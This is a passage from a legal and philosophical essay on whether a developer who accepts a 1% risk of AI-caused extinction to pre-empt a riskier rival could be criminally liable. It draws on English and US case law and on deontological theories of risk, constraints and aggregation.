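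Public nuisance seems the most promising English charge. Judges were using it against dangerous businesses long before Parliament put it into statute. In *R v Lister* (1857), they upheld the conviction of merchants who had stored large amounts of naphtha, a highly inflammable liquid, in a London warehouse. The offence did not require an explosion. Section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 replaced the old offence, and it lists death first in its definition of serious harm. Prosecutors have mostly used it against protesters, including climate activists who planned to block the M25 motorway, but its wording does not limit it to them.

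The developer could plead that the rival gave her a reasonable excuse, but it is unclear what this would add in a case of recklessness. If the prosecution has already proved that the risk was unreasonable in the circumstances as she believed them to be, she will struggle to show that she had a reasonable excuse for taking it. Because the charge is public nuisance rather than murder, she could also plead duress or necessity, at least in principle.

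Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act is probably the charge she should fear most, even though it carries a lower sentence, because the prosecution need not prove that anyone was reckless. In a 1993 case, the Science Museum in London had failed to maintain its rooftop cooling towers, and they might have spread the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. The Court of Appeal held that exposing the public to the possibility of danger was enough, so the prosecution did not have to show that any visitor had inhaled the bacteria. The risk must be real, and a court will ignore one that is trivial or fanciful.

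Her company would then have to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable. Courts excuse an employer only if the cost and trouble of removing the risk would be grossly disproportionate to it. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the Act, has suggested that members of the public should not normally face a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year from an industrial activity. If the developer's 1% risk fell within a single year, it would be a hundred times that limit.

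The rival's 3% does not fit easily into this defence. Section 3 covers risks from the employer's own business. It is not obvious that a chemical company could justify a leaking tank by showing that a worse company would take over its customers if it closed. A judge might make an exception where closing would increase the danger to the same people, but the Act does not clearly provide for one. The company is the main defendant under section 3, although the developer could be personally liable if the offence happened with her consent or through her neglect.

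In the United States, reckless endangerment is a state offence. The Model Penal Code applies it to conduct that "may place" someone in danger, so the prosecutor need not identify a person who was actually in danger. California has no general offence of this kind.

Whether a small probability of harm is enough for a conviction can depend on how the offence is worded, as two HIV cases show. In *United States v. Gutierrez* (2015), an airman who had sex without telling his partners he had HIV was convicted of assault by a means "likely" to cause death or serious injury. The highest American military court set that conviction aside because a risk of at most 1 in 500 did not meet that standard. In *R v Thornton* (1991), a Canadian man gave blood although he knew he had tested positive. Screening caught more than 99% of infected donations, including his. The Ontario Court of Appeal still upheld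 his conviction for endangering the public, reasoning that even a slight risk is a danger when the possible harm is catastrophic.

*Thornton* is the closest of these authorities to the developer's case, and it counts against her. Her 1% risk is about the same size as his, and the catastrophe she risks is vastly greater. But Thornton had no comparable reason for giving his blood, as he did not claim that someone with a worse disease would otherwise have given theirs.

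A court could also order her to stop without deciding that she was guilty of anything. English judges can grant an injunction against a harm that has not happened yet, but they usually want a strong probability that it will. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court required the person asking for a preliminary injunction to show that irreparable harm was likely, not just possible. Extinction would be irreparable, but a 1% risk does not make it likely. English courts have been more willing to accept a lower probability when the harm is more serious, so they might be more likely to stop her.

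### The debate about endangerment suits

In 2026, some people who want to stop the AI companies have asked whether they need new laws to do it. Recklessly endangering life is already a crime in many places, and they see no reason to exempt danger that comes from a computer. A man who fires a gun into the air over a town is guilty even if the bullet lands in a field. A builder who uses substandard materials in a bridge endangers everyone who crosses it, and critics of the AI companies say the companies' safety work is no better.

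They have also compared an AI system to a dangerous pet, because it may act on its own and its owner may be unable to control it. *Knoller* gives this comparison some support. The court blamed Knoller for taking Bane through the building unmuzzled when she knew that he was aggressive and that she could not hold him. The prosecution did not have to prove that she wanted him to attack. However, the jury in her case could consider a woman's death as well as about 30 earlier incidents, while a prosecutor who wants to act before the first death would have only the incidents.

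The main doubt about such a case, raised even by people sympathetic to the idea, is that American courts dislike speculating about what might kill people. They are more comfortable with conduct that has killed before, such as drunk driving, and no AI system has caused an extinction. The prosecutor would need to show that the conduct resembled something courts already recognise as dangerous. A judge could easily accept that a stolen van is as dangerous as a stolen car, but would find it much harder to accept that training a large AI system is like firing into a crowd.

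The critics have also asked how far experts must agree, and no statute gives a figure. The prosecutor would call witnesses who think the risk is 10% or more, the defence would call others who think it is close to zero, and jurors would have to choose between them with no past cases from which to estimate the risk. If the charge requires proof of the risk beyond reasonable doubt, that disagreement may be enough for an acquittal.

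The developer's stated estimate of 1% makes the prosecutor's task a little easier. It is good evidence that she was aware of a risk, and awareness is often the hardest part of recklessness to prove. But section 78 also requires that her act actually create a risk, which her estimate does not prove, so she could argue at trial that she had been too pessimistic. That argument would weaken her plea, which relies on the same sort of estimate for her rival.

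Somebody would also have to bring the case. In the United States, public officials bring almost all criminal prosecutions, and they may not want to be the first to try this. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the alleged use of ChatGPT to help plan a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University, but that is a conventional kind of case about deaths that have already occurred. In England, a private person can start a prosecution for public nuisance, although the Director of Public Prosecutions can take it over and stop it. Health and safety prosecutions must be brought by an inspector or have the Director's consent.

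A court may first hear the argument from defendants rather than a prosecutor. Activists facing trial over attempts to obstruct OpenAI's work planned to plead necessity, arguing that they were trying to prevent a catastrophe. They would have to prove some of the same facts as a prosecutor in an endangerment case, but less would be at stake, because a ruling that excused a protest would have smaller consequences than one that closed down an industry.

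### Proposals for new law

In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon argued for an international crime of "postericide", which a person would commit by intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. Nobody would have to die for the crime to be committed, so a court could try it before a catastrophe happened. The law would explicitly protect future people as well as those alive now.

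McKinnon had climate change in mind, where it is hard to blame any one person for a danger that billions of people help to create. The developer is easier to blame, because her one system creates the whole 1% risk. But it is unclear how likely extinction must be before conduct is "fit" to cause it. Recklessness also depends on whether the risk was worth running, so although postericide would be the right charge, the developer could still point to her rival in her defence.

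States would also have to agree to create the crime. The International Criminal Court cannot try it under its present statute, and governments that are backing their own AI companies seem unlikely to expose those companies' executives to prosecution.

Another proposal puts the duty on governments. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to regulate AI because of the danger of extinction. They apply the precautionary principle, a rule best known from environmental law under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay preventing serious and irreversible harm, to the right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them. On this view, a government must act if the risk is above zero and the harm would be irreversible, even if experts disagree about the probability.

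The proposal does not depend on an exact figure, which a criminal prosecutor would struggle to prove. Druzin and colleagues also point out that existing rules, including the European Union's AI Act, deal with narrower problems and do not directly address extinction. But they acknowledge that lawyers still debate the precise content of the precautionary principle. A duty on states would also not make the developer a criminal unless her government passed a law to carry it out and she broke that law.

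Precaution is also an unclear guide when there is danger on both sides. On a precautionary approach, the developer should not run the 1% risk, and her government should not ignore the rival's 3% risk. A government could avoid both risks by stopping both companies, and she would then have no defence to plead. But if the rival works under a government that refuses to act, her own government faces the same choice she did.

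## Test the reasons for the bar against a small chance of killing

In England, the charges the developer would most likely face, manslaughter and public nuisance, are outside the bar. A prosecutor might still ask the judges to extend it, as the House of Lords extended it to attempted murder in *Gotts*. The court would then have to decide which of the reasons in *Dudley and Stephens* and *Howe* still make sense when nobody intends a death and probably nobody will die.

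### The eight reasons

Coleridge's first reason was that there is no measure for comparing the value of lives. People who take risks seldom need one. A council that lets lorries use the high street accepts a small chance that one of them will kill a pedestrian, but it doesn't have to decide that shoppers are worth less than drivers. The developer doesn't judge anyone less worth saving either, so this reason mostly doesn't apply.

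The second reason was that the person who profits from the killing would also judge whether it was necessary. This reason is stronger when the chance of killing is small. The Exeter jury could find out afterwards whether Dudley had been starving, but a jury that tries the developer after a successful launch learns almost nothing about whether her 1% risk estimate was right. The launch had a 99% chance of going well if she was right and a 90% chance if the true risk was 10%, so its success is only weak evidence for her figure over the higher one. She also supplied the 3% estimate for her rival, and she makes money if the court believes both numbers.

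Coleridge's third reason was that a person may have a duty to die. Asking someone to accept a 3% chance of death is easier than asking them to starve, so in one way this reason applies more readily to the developer than to Dudley. But she would also be accepting the 3% on everyone else's behalf, whereas the soldiers on the *Birkenhead* gave up only their own places in the boats.

He feared that the plea would spread to other crimes, but courts already consider similar reasons in crimes of risk, because they can't decide whether a risk was unreasonable without hearing why the defendant took it. Grove's point, that one permitted killing leads to the next, is harder to dismiss. If the developer is allowed to run a 1% risk this year because of a rival, the same reason would allow her to run another next year if the rival is still there.

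Lord Hailsham argued in *Howe* that an innocent person's life is worth at least as much as the defendant's. If the two lives are worth the same, the harm is equal whether a man kills or is killed. But suppose a gang will shoot him unless he drives through a red light, with a 1% chance of killing a cyclist. The expected harm is much lower if he drives through, so Hailsham's premise supports the defence in this case.

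The same example spoils the argument from heroism. The man would have to die in order to spare a stranger a 1% risk, which is a larger sacrifice for a smaller benefit than anything in *Howe*. (The developer would mostly have to give up her company, so heroism is not quite the word for what the law would be asking of her.)

The worry about terrorists and gangs gives little support to a new bar, because English law already allows duress on a manslaughter charge and relies on the limits in *Hasan* to prevent abuse. A similar worry applies to businesses, though, because two companies can each defend a dangerous project by pointing to the other, and each company's plea gets stronger as the other behaves more recklessly.

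The last reason was that officials can show mercy. This works better for risk than for murder, since the judge can choose the sentence for manslaughter or public nuisance. That discretion would make a bar less harmful for risk than for murder, but it doesn't justify having one.

That would leave the court with a good reason to distrust the developer's figures, a worry about repetition, and the constraint against killing the innocent. The constraint is the most important. Hale, Hailsham and Lord Mackay all thought that a person may not choose to kill an innocent person even if more people would otherwise die. None of them explained how this applies to someone who will probably kill nobody.

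### Four ways to extend the constraint

Philosophers have had the same trouble. They usually argue about killing with examples in which the outcome is certain, such as a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody turns it towards one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that principles drawn from these examples are hard to apply to acts that only might kill. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, treats this as a paradox for absolutists, who believe that some acts are wrong however much good they would do.

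Let *p* be the probability that an act kills an innocent person. There are four main ways to extend the constraint to cases where *p* is less than 100%.

| Constraint | What it forbids | Does it forbid the developer's 1%? |
|---|---|---|
| Any chance | Every act for which *p* is above zero | Yes |
| Threshold | Every act for which *p* is above a fixed level *t* | Only if *t* is below 1% |
| Weighted | An act for which *p* × *W* is greater than the good it does, where *W* is the weight of the wrong of killing | Depends on *W* and on the good she does |
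| Intention | Every act by which someone means to kill an innocent person, whatever *p* is | No |

An absolutist could also forbid only acts that are certain to kill. As Huemer notes, that would make the constraint pointless, because almost nothing is certain. Even Dudley could not have been certain that his knife would kill.

### Any chance at all

A rule against any chance of killing would forbid people to drive their friends to the airport, since they might hit a pedestrian. It would forbid the developer to go ahead with her system, but it would also forbid her to stop, since an engineer she sends home might hit someone on the way.

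Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, describes a rule that keeps most of this strictness without forbidding every act. Under this rule, people should choose the act that best avoids wrongdoing, and consider how much good each act does only to break ties. He calls the rule lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Since the rule compares the available acts with one another, it always permits at least one of them.

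The developer would have to stop, because her engineers' driving is much less dangerous than her system. She would have to stop even if the rival's system were certain to kill everyone, since that would be the rival's wrong, not hers. The rule would also keep most people off the roads. Lee-Stronach accepts that on this view even the slightest chance of acting rightly outweighs any amount of good, however certain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the approach "implausibly fanatical". The encyclopedia also mentions a version by Lee-Stronach that ignores very small probabilities. But somebody would then have to decide which probabilities are small enough to ignore, which makes the rule look more like a threshold.

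### A threshold

A threshold allows ordinary driving and forbids Russian roulette, but the number is hard to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses 0.1% as an illustration and Huemer uses 10%, so the developer's 1% is above one threshold and below the other. It is also strange for a tiny increase in risk to matter so much. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney asks how a 27% chance of breaking a promise could be perfectly all right if a 28% chance is strictly forbidden.

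Tarsney nevertheless tries to derive a threshold. In his example, he has a ticket for a big game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house this afternoon. He can't remember, and he can't reach her. There are four possible outcomes, which an absolutist about promises would rank from worst to best:

1. He goes to the game and breaks a promise.
2. He paints the house, although he never promised to.
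3. He goes to the game, having promised nothing.
4. He paints the house and keeps a promise.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that he promised. Painting is certain to give him at least outcome 2, while the game has only a 50% chance of doing so. Both have a 50% chance of giving him at least outcome 3, and only painting can give him outcome 4. Painting is therefore at least as likely as the game to reach any given level or better, and more likely for some levels. Economists call this stochastic dominance, and Tarsney argues that nobody could have a good reason to choose the dominated option. If the chance of a promise is only 49%, the game has a 51% chance of reaching outcome 3 or better and painting has a 49% chance, so painting no longer dominates.

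This gives a threshold of one half without our having to say exactly how bad it is to break a promise. If the same argument applies to killing, the developer's 1% is far below the limit. But Tarsney concedes that one half seems much too lax for the most serious constraints, since a judge ought to worry about punishing an innocent man even if the chance of his innocence is only 49%. His argument sets an outer limit and leaves room for stricter rules. The limit also falls to 40% if the person deciding is unsure whether he would enjoy the game, and it can come close to zero if he is uncertain enough about everything else at stake. The argument is therefore a good reason to condemn a developer who runs a 60% risk, but it does little to clear one who runs a 1% risk.

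### Risks that add up

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith found another problem with thresholds in 2006. In their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. He believes he ought to kill people who attack others on purpose, but must never kill someone who endangers others innocently. He can't tell which kind either skier is.

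Suppose the threshold is 5% and each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. The marksman may shoot either one, but he may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%. Judging each shot separately would permit both, but Jackson and Smith then imagine that he can kill both men with one bullet. It would be very odd if he were allowed to kill them with two bullets but not with one.

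Huemer's version of the objection is that a threshold for risk violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If someone may do A whether or not she does B, and may do B whether or not she does A, then she may do both. (The "whether or not" excludes cases like a bomb that becomes safe if she cuts either of two wires but explodes if she cuts both.)

His main example is criminal punishment. Suppose courts convict people only when the chance of their innocence is a thousandth of the threshold. After millions of trials, they will still almost certainly have punished somebody innocent, so a limit on the total risk would force the courts to close. Giving each juror a personal limit would be no better. A juror who had once convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent might need to be 99% sure of guilt at his next trial, while a newcomer beside him needed to be only 95% sure.

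AI companies face this problem in practice because they train one system after another. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and a developer plans 100 training runs, each with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. Each run is below the threshold, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one run ends in disaster is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The total passes 1% on the eleventh run.

A threshold that applies to each decision also encourages her to split up her risks. If a single large run would carry a 5% risk, she could divide it into about fifty stages of 0.1% and stay within the rule. Limiting the total would prevent this, but she would then need to know when to start counting and whether her rival's runs count too. Adding up the risks could also overstate the danger. If all 100 runs share a flaw that would have shown itself in the first, the whole series may be hardly more dangerous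 than one run.

### Protecting people one at a time

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that constraints protect each person separately. The marksman must therefore consider his chance of wronging each skier, which is 4%. Neither skier faces the 7.84% chance that he wrongs at least one of them, so neither could complain about it. Courts can also respect the constraint against punishing the innocent, since each defendant faces only a small chance of wrongful punishment, even though the system will almost certainly punish some innocent people.

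This reply is attractive because a wrong usually has a victim, who is the one with the complaint. It doesn't work for the 100 training runs, though, because each run endangers the same people. By the end, every person on Earth has faced a total risk of about 9.5% and can complain about all of it. Huemer points out that the adding-up problem returns whenever someone endangers the same person repeatedly. He grants that such cases may seem less troubling because they are rarer, but they are the normal case with extinction risk.

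In his more violent counterexample, the threshold is 10%, and a soldier fighting a just war can end it in either of two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk, so the rule tells him to destroy a city. Even people who favour looking at individual complaints will probably conclude that the total risk across people must matter in some cases.

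### One decision at a time

Tarsney prefers to assess risk separately for each choice. A person who accepts a constraint against lying will not tell one lie today to avoid telling five next week, so he already refuses to add up wrongs across different occasions. Tarsney concludes that such a person shouldn't add up risks across occasions either. The marksman makes two choices, one about each skier, even if he carries them out with a single bullet, and both are permissible.

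However, if the marksman can only shoot both skiers or neither, he has just one choice, and it carries the full 7.84% risk. He may therefore kill both with one bullet only if he also had the option of killing them separately. Tarsney admits this is extremely counterintuitive.

On this view, the developer could run all 100 training runs if she decided on each one separately. If a data centre would sell her the runs only as a block that she couldn't cancel, she would face one decision with a 9.5% risk. It seems wrong that her contract should make the moral difference, but deciding separately does have the advantage that she can stop if the evidence gets worse.

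Tarsney also sets out an argument against absolutism that happens to start with a 1% risk. Each step seems to follow from the one before:

1. A person may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others for certain.
2. A thousand people may each do this separately, endangering different people and saving different groups, although at least one innocent person will almost certainly die.
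3. One person may do it a thousand times in her life.
4. She may do it a thousand times at the same moment.
5. She may do it by pressing one master button instead of a thousand separate ones.
6. She may press the master button even if there are no others, so that she has only one choice to make.
7. She may press it even if she is certain to kill exactly ten innocent people.
8. She may press it even if she knows their names.

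By the end of the argument, she is permitted to kill ten innocent people to save ten thousand, which an absolutist denies. Anyone who rejects step 1 is close to forbidding every risk, so an absolutist has to reject a later step. Tarsney thinks step 6 is the least bad one to reject.

English law would probably stop allowing the defence a little earlier. If the deaths would be accidents, a thousand separate acts with a 1% risk each look like a thousand acts of recklessness. But someone who knowingly presses one button that is virtually certain to kill may have intended a death under *Woollin*, and the charge could then be murder. So the bar might begin to apply around steps 4 and 5, where only the timing and the number of buttons change. A court may accept that because it has to draw the line somewhere, but the line is based more on convenience than on principle.

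### Weighing the wrong by its probability

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolutism. If the certainty of killing someone counts against an act with weight *W*, then a probability *p* of killing counts against it with weight *p* × *W*. One hundred training runs at 0.1% then weigh about as much as a single run at 9.5%, so the developer gains nothing by splitting the risk across runs. The drawback is that a large enough benefit can justify even an act that is certain to kill. Huemer accepts this because *W* can be so large that it happens only in extreme circumstances.

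This answer could be very hard on the developer, though it may look like the most lenient one. Suppose killing people is *k* times as bad as letting somebody else kill them. The weighted risk is then 0.01 × *k* if she goes ahead and 0.03 if she stops, so her plea succeeds only if *k* is less than 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a constraint that permits killing one innocent person only to save 1,000 or more, which would make *k* about 1,000. With that figure, she could not run her 1% risk even to stop a rival who was certain to kill everyone.

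That is very hard to believe. It suggests either that the right weight for a deliberate killing is far too high for an accidental one, or that it matters that the same people are in danger whatever she does.

There is also a way to combine weighing with an absolute ban on certain killing. Lee-Stronach arrives at it by proving which kinds of absolutism can handle risk, starting from conditions that both sides seem to accept. A moral theory should give a verdict on every act. It should permit some acts that might break a constraint, and forbid others even though they are not certain to break it. It should treat morally equivalent acts alike, however someone describes them. And if a person must choose between two acts that are otherwise equally good, it should permit only the less wrongful one.

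Lee-Stronach proves that no absolutist theory can meet these conditions if its verdict on an act's risk doesn't depend on the alternatives. A theory with a fixed threshold is one example. It can permit each of several risks but forbid them as a series. It also can't rank options that are all over the threshold. If the threshold is 1% and a developer must choose between a 2% risk and a 5% risk, the theory forbids both equally, although the 5% risk is plainly worse.

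Comparing the options by their expected value doesn't save absolutism either if every benefit counts in full, because enough small benefits will outweigh any wrong. But Lee-Stronach shows that two rules meet all the conditions. One is the lexicographic rule, and the other limits how much good can count in favour of an act that does wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates such a ceiling with an example in which the value of saving lives never exceeds 100, however many people survive, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Nobody may then do something certain to kill an innocent person, whatever the benefit, but someone may run a risk of up to 10% of killing one if the benefit is large enough.

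Whether the developer's 1% risk is permissible on these numbers depends on how killings add up. If each victim counts as a further −1,000, a 1% risk of killing more than ten people has an expected value below −100, and nothing could justify it. If the constraint is only against being a killer, however many people are killed, her risk has an expected value of −10 and she may be able to justify it. Lee-Stronach's proof is compatible with both views, but the second would treat killing everyone as no worse than killing one person, so the first seems much more plausible.

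A ceiling also needs a justification, since it is not obvious why saving someone's life should count for less when other people have been saved too. Lee-Stronach answers that the value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong to achieve it. If a city owes its happiness to the torture of a child, making the city happy may have little moral value. This is persuasive about torture but less so about risk, because people whom the developer saved from her rival would have gained just as much even though she had endangered them to do it.

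### Confining the constraint to intention

Many absolutists accept the doctrine of double effect, under which it is always wrong to harm innocent people intentionally but sometimes permissible to harm them as a side effect. A pilot who bombs a military target can't know that he will kill no civilians, but he can apparently know that he isn't trying to kill any. The constraint could then be absolute without forbidding ordinary activities that carry a small risk of killing someone.

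Jackson and Smith objected that people are not always certain of their own intentions. Huemer thinks absolutists could answer this by counting only conscious intentions, but he raises a different objection. Suppose a pilot bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering, and later says he never intended to harm *innocent* people. He did not care whether they were innocent, and his plan would have worked just as well if they had all been soldiers. Absolutists have to reject this excuse. They must then decide how probable a target's innocence has to be before attacking him is forbidden, so they still face the problem of risk.

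The developer doesn't have this difficulty, since she isn't trying to harm anyone. But a constraint on intention alone has another weakness, because it sets no upper limit on the risk. She could take a 90% risk of extinction without violating it, as long as she hoped extinction wouldn't happen. Defenders of double effect usually avoid this by adding that the good must be important enough to justify the side effect. English law does something similar with its test of virtual certainty and its rules on recklessness.

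This version is closest to the existing bar, since Coleridge and Lord Jauncey both stressed the intention to kill. A court that adopted it would not extend the bar to the developer, but would still have to decide whether her reasons were good enough.

### Risk as a different kind of act

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects the idea that ethics should deal with risk by multiplying by a probability. In his view, moral rules apply to what people do intentionally, and the risk changes what they are doing. Killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are therefore different kinds of act. He suggests, as an example, that people may not kill, may endanger a life only to secure a very significant good, and may impose trivial risks for small goods.

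The probability of death does not settle whether an act counts as endangering someone. Tenenbaum describes himself as a below-average driver and a phenomenally bad shot, so he may be more likely to kill a man by driving him home than by shooting at him from ten metres away. Yet only the shooting counts as endangering the man. Tenenbaum is also confident that holding a baby out of a top-floor window for fresh air endangers it and that taking a child white-water rafting is acceptable, though he has no idea which is riskier.

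One of Tenenbaum's examples suggests that the developer can't dismiss a 1% chance of killing everyone as trivial. A man charges children $20 to pet his llama, which he knows doesn't spit. Then he learns that one girl has an allergy so severe that she would be in agony for the rest of her life if it spat on her. He has learned nothing new about the llama, but with the stakes this high it no longer seems right to say that he knows it won't spit, so letting her pet it would endanger her. The stakes are far higher for the developer, so she would need a very significant good to justify the risk. Keeping out a rival with a 3% risk might be one.

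Tenenbaum accepts that a series of permissible acts can be impermissible as a whole, and he regards this as an advantage of his view. Suppose he takes his dog to an office where one unknown colleague is allergic to dogs. The dog would harm the colleague only if they got stuck together in a broken lift, so the risk is trivial. Then he gets a job operating the lift, and rides up and down with the dog all day. Each trip is as safe as before, but he should probably leave the dog at home.

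The 100 training runs look much like those trips. The developer could reply that a research programme is more than a collection of runs, just as a system of justice is more than a collection of trials. Tenenbaum does think setting up a system of justice is a different act from holding a trial. But a larger purpose can't be enough by itself to excuse the runs, because then any company could excuse a dangerous series of runs by calling it a programme.

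The main weakness of this account is that "endangering" has no clear boundary. Tenenbaum thinks it shouldn't have one. If it is wrong to shoot at an attacker because the bullet will probably hit a bystander, aiming a millimetre further from the bystander doesn't make it right. Jurors already apply vague words such as "unreasonable", so vagueness doesn't rule the account out. But it would give little help to a developer who wanted to know in advance whether she could run a 1% risk.

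Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, compares two cases in which a risk of killing comes true. In both, Allie, a demolition worker, blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In the first, she had good reason to think the building was empty, and the chance that someone was there was 1%. In the second, she could hear a voice that might have been a television, and the chance was 80%. Lazar argues that the second killing is itself a worse wrong. Many people would say instead that she did the same wrong both times but deserves more blame in the second case.

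Part of his argument is about respect. If Allie goes ahead with the demolition at an 80% chance of killing Bruce, she treats his life as worth no more than 1.25 times the profit. At 1%, she may value it at up to 100 times the profit. The rest is about security. Someone willing to go ahead at 80% makes other people's survival depend much more on luck.

By this reasoning, a developer who ran a 1% risk purely because she expected to make $1 billion would be valuing all 8.2 billion lives together at no more than $100 billion, or about $12 each. That doesn't follow if she is trying to prevent the rival's 3% risk, because she is then weighing lives against lives. Lazar would still count the risk against her, because he thinks a greater risk increases the amount of good needed to justify an act, even when the act is justified overall.

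Lazar judges an agent by the probability she sincerely and sanely believes. If a developer honestly puts the risk at 1% when the evidence points to 80%, she shows no more disrespect than a developer whose estimate of 1% is correct. This is a serious drawback in an industry where optimists are the most likely to go ahead. His account also compares wrongs without setting a limit on acceptable risk, so it would help a judge choose a sentence more than decide whether to hear the plea.

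## See how the risk is spread: one in a hundred for each person, or for all at once

The developer might argue that she imposes only a small risk on each person, since she adds 1% to everyone's chance of dying, including her own. If she had put the whole danger on a single village, the villagers could complain that they were bearing it for the rest of the world, but nobody can make that complaint when everyone bears the same risk.

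This argument has some merit, because she has at least been even-handed. But each person's risk doesn't shrink when more people share it. Everyone on Earth bears the full 1%, and would still bear it if there were half as many people. And 1% is not a small risk. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of the population. If the danger all fell within one year, it would more than double an average person's chance of dying in that year.

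The number of people in danger affects how likely it is that somebody will die, but only if each of them faces a separate risk.

### The chemist and the developer

The developer can be compared with a chemist who is about to release a gas that will reach all 8.2 billion people and give each a separate 1% chance of a fatal reaction. A rival's gas would give each person a 3% chance, and releasing hers will keep his off the market. The chemist imposes an independent risk, whereas the developer imposes a correlated one, in which everyone survives or everyone dies together. In both cases each person has a 1% chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is 82 million.

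In the chemist's case, the number who die will also be very close to 82 million. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total is likely to stray from the average, is √(8.2 billion × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 9,000. So there is roughly a 95% chance that the death toll will be within 18,000 of 82 million. The chance that nobody will die is 0.99 to the power of 8.2 billion, a decimal with nearly 36 million zeros before its first nonzero digit. In the developer's case, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does.

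The two risks are the same for one person and move apart as the number of people grows.

| People in danger | Expected deaths | Chance that someone dies if the risk is independent | Chance that someone dies if the risk is correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 63.4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.996% | 1% |
| 8.2 billion | 82 million | Practically 100% | 1% |

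The chemist's risk is also much easier to measure. A leak at her factory that reached 1,000 people would kill about ten, and she would soon find out if the true rate was 5%. The developer can't learn from a small disaster like this, because her system might harm nobody in a thousand trials and then kill everyone. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that when experts give an exact probability, the possibility that they are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk for everybody else. This worry applies much more to the developer's 1% than to the chemist's.

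### Knowing that somebody will die

An English prosecutor could probably charge the chemist with murder. Under *Woollin*, a jury may find that she intended to kill if death was virtually certain and she knew it. Not knowing who would die wouldn't help her, just as a man who throws a grenade into a crowded room is guilty of murder even if he has no idea whom it will kill. The bar would then stop the chemist from pleading duress or necessity, so the jury could not acquit her on the ground that her rival's gas would have killed 246 million.

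The developer would face a manslaughter charge at most, because no death was virtually certain, and the jury could then take her rival into account. The law therefore treats the chemist more harshly than the developer, even though the chemist will almost certainly leave 99% of humanity alive and the developer might kill everyone.

However, courts don't treat everyone who foresees a death as a killer. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the American law professor Kenneth Simons discusses the owner of a large construction project who knows from experience that some workers will die or be seriously injured, even if he takes every reasonable precaution. Simons calls this statistical knowledge, and contrasts it with knowing that an act will harm a particular person. Nobody charges the owner with murder, and if he took proper care, he isn't even negligent.

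One reason is that statistical knowledge depends so much on how many people are exposed to the risk. Suppose each worker has a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying in an accident each year. A firm with ten workers has a 0.02% chance of a death this year. A firm with 500,000 workers should expect ten deaths, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. The two firms may be equally careful. If statistical knowledge were enough for murder, the directors of the large firm would be murderers because they employ more people, and they could avoid this by splitting the business into 50,000 firms of ten.

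The owner's knowledge is also about a whole year's work on hundreds of sites, taken together. Any single decision in that year, such as sending a man up a ladder, is very unlikely to kill anyone.

The bar itself is a more awkward reason for courts to deny that builders intend the deaths. An owner charged with recklessness can answer that the bridge or the hospital was worth the risk. If a court called the same deaths intentional, he could make that argument only as a plea of necessity, which the bar excludes. To keep builders out of prison, the courts must therefore either deny that they intend the deaths or give up the bar.

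The American Law Institute has drawn a similar line for civil claims. Its restatement of torts treats a harm as intended if the defendant was substantially certain it would happen, but a comment recommends limiting this to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of people in a localised area. Prosecutors were also cautious after three teenagers died in a burning Ford Pinto in Indiana in 1978. They charged Ford with reckless homicide, not murder, and the jury acquitted the company.

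None of this would help the chemist much. She kills by opening one valve on one afternoon, her death rate is 500 times the builder's, and her victims didn't take a job with her. The Institute's comment might help her in a civil case, because the world's population is not a small class, but its drafters were presumably thinking of factories, not poisoners.

The developer comes closer to virtual certainty about a much smaller danger than extinction. Suppose a billion people use her system, and each has a separate 1 in 10 million chance of dying because of it, perhaps after bad medical advice. About 100 of them will die, and the chance that none will is almost zero. She can therefore be sure that her product will kill people, but she can't be sure that it will cause extinction. A court would probably treat her like the builder, since the deaths would come from billions of separate conversations,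 none of them likely to kill.

### Which of them does worse?

Many people would rank the two in the opposite order from the criminal law. The chemist's gas would kill about as many people as the Second World War did, but more than 8.1 billion would survive and go on having children. Suppose that humanity would otherwise have another 100 billion descendants. The developer's 1% risk would then also prevent one billion future lives on average, while the gas would hardly affect that number. Philosophers disagree about whether never being born is a loss to anyone, but a count of present deaths leaves that question out.

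On the other side, the chemist is certain to violate a constraint against killing, while the developer probably won't. The people left behind also matter. If a woman with 150 friends and relatives survives the chemist's act, there is a 78% chance that at least one of them will be dead. If she survives the developer's, she will have lost none of them.

The developer's risk is also equal in a sense. The 82 million people killed by the gas lose everything while their neighbours lose nothing, whereas extinction would leave nobody better off than anyone else. This seems a weak point in favour of the developer's risk, since people would be equal only because everyone had died.

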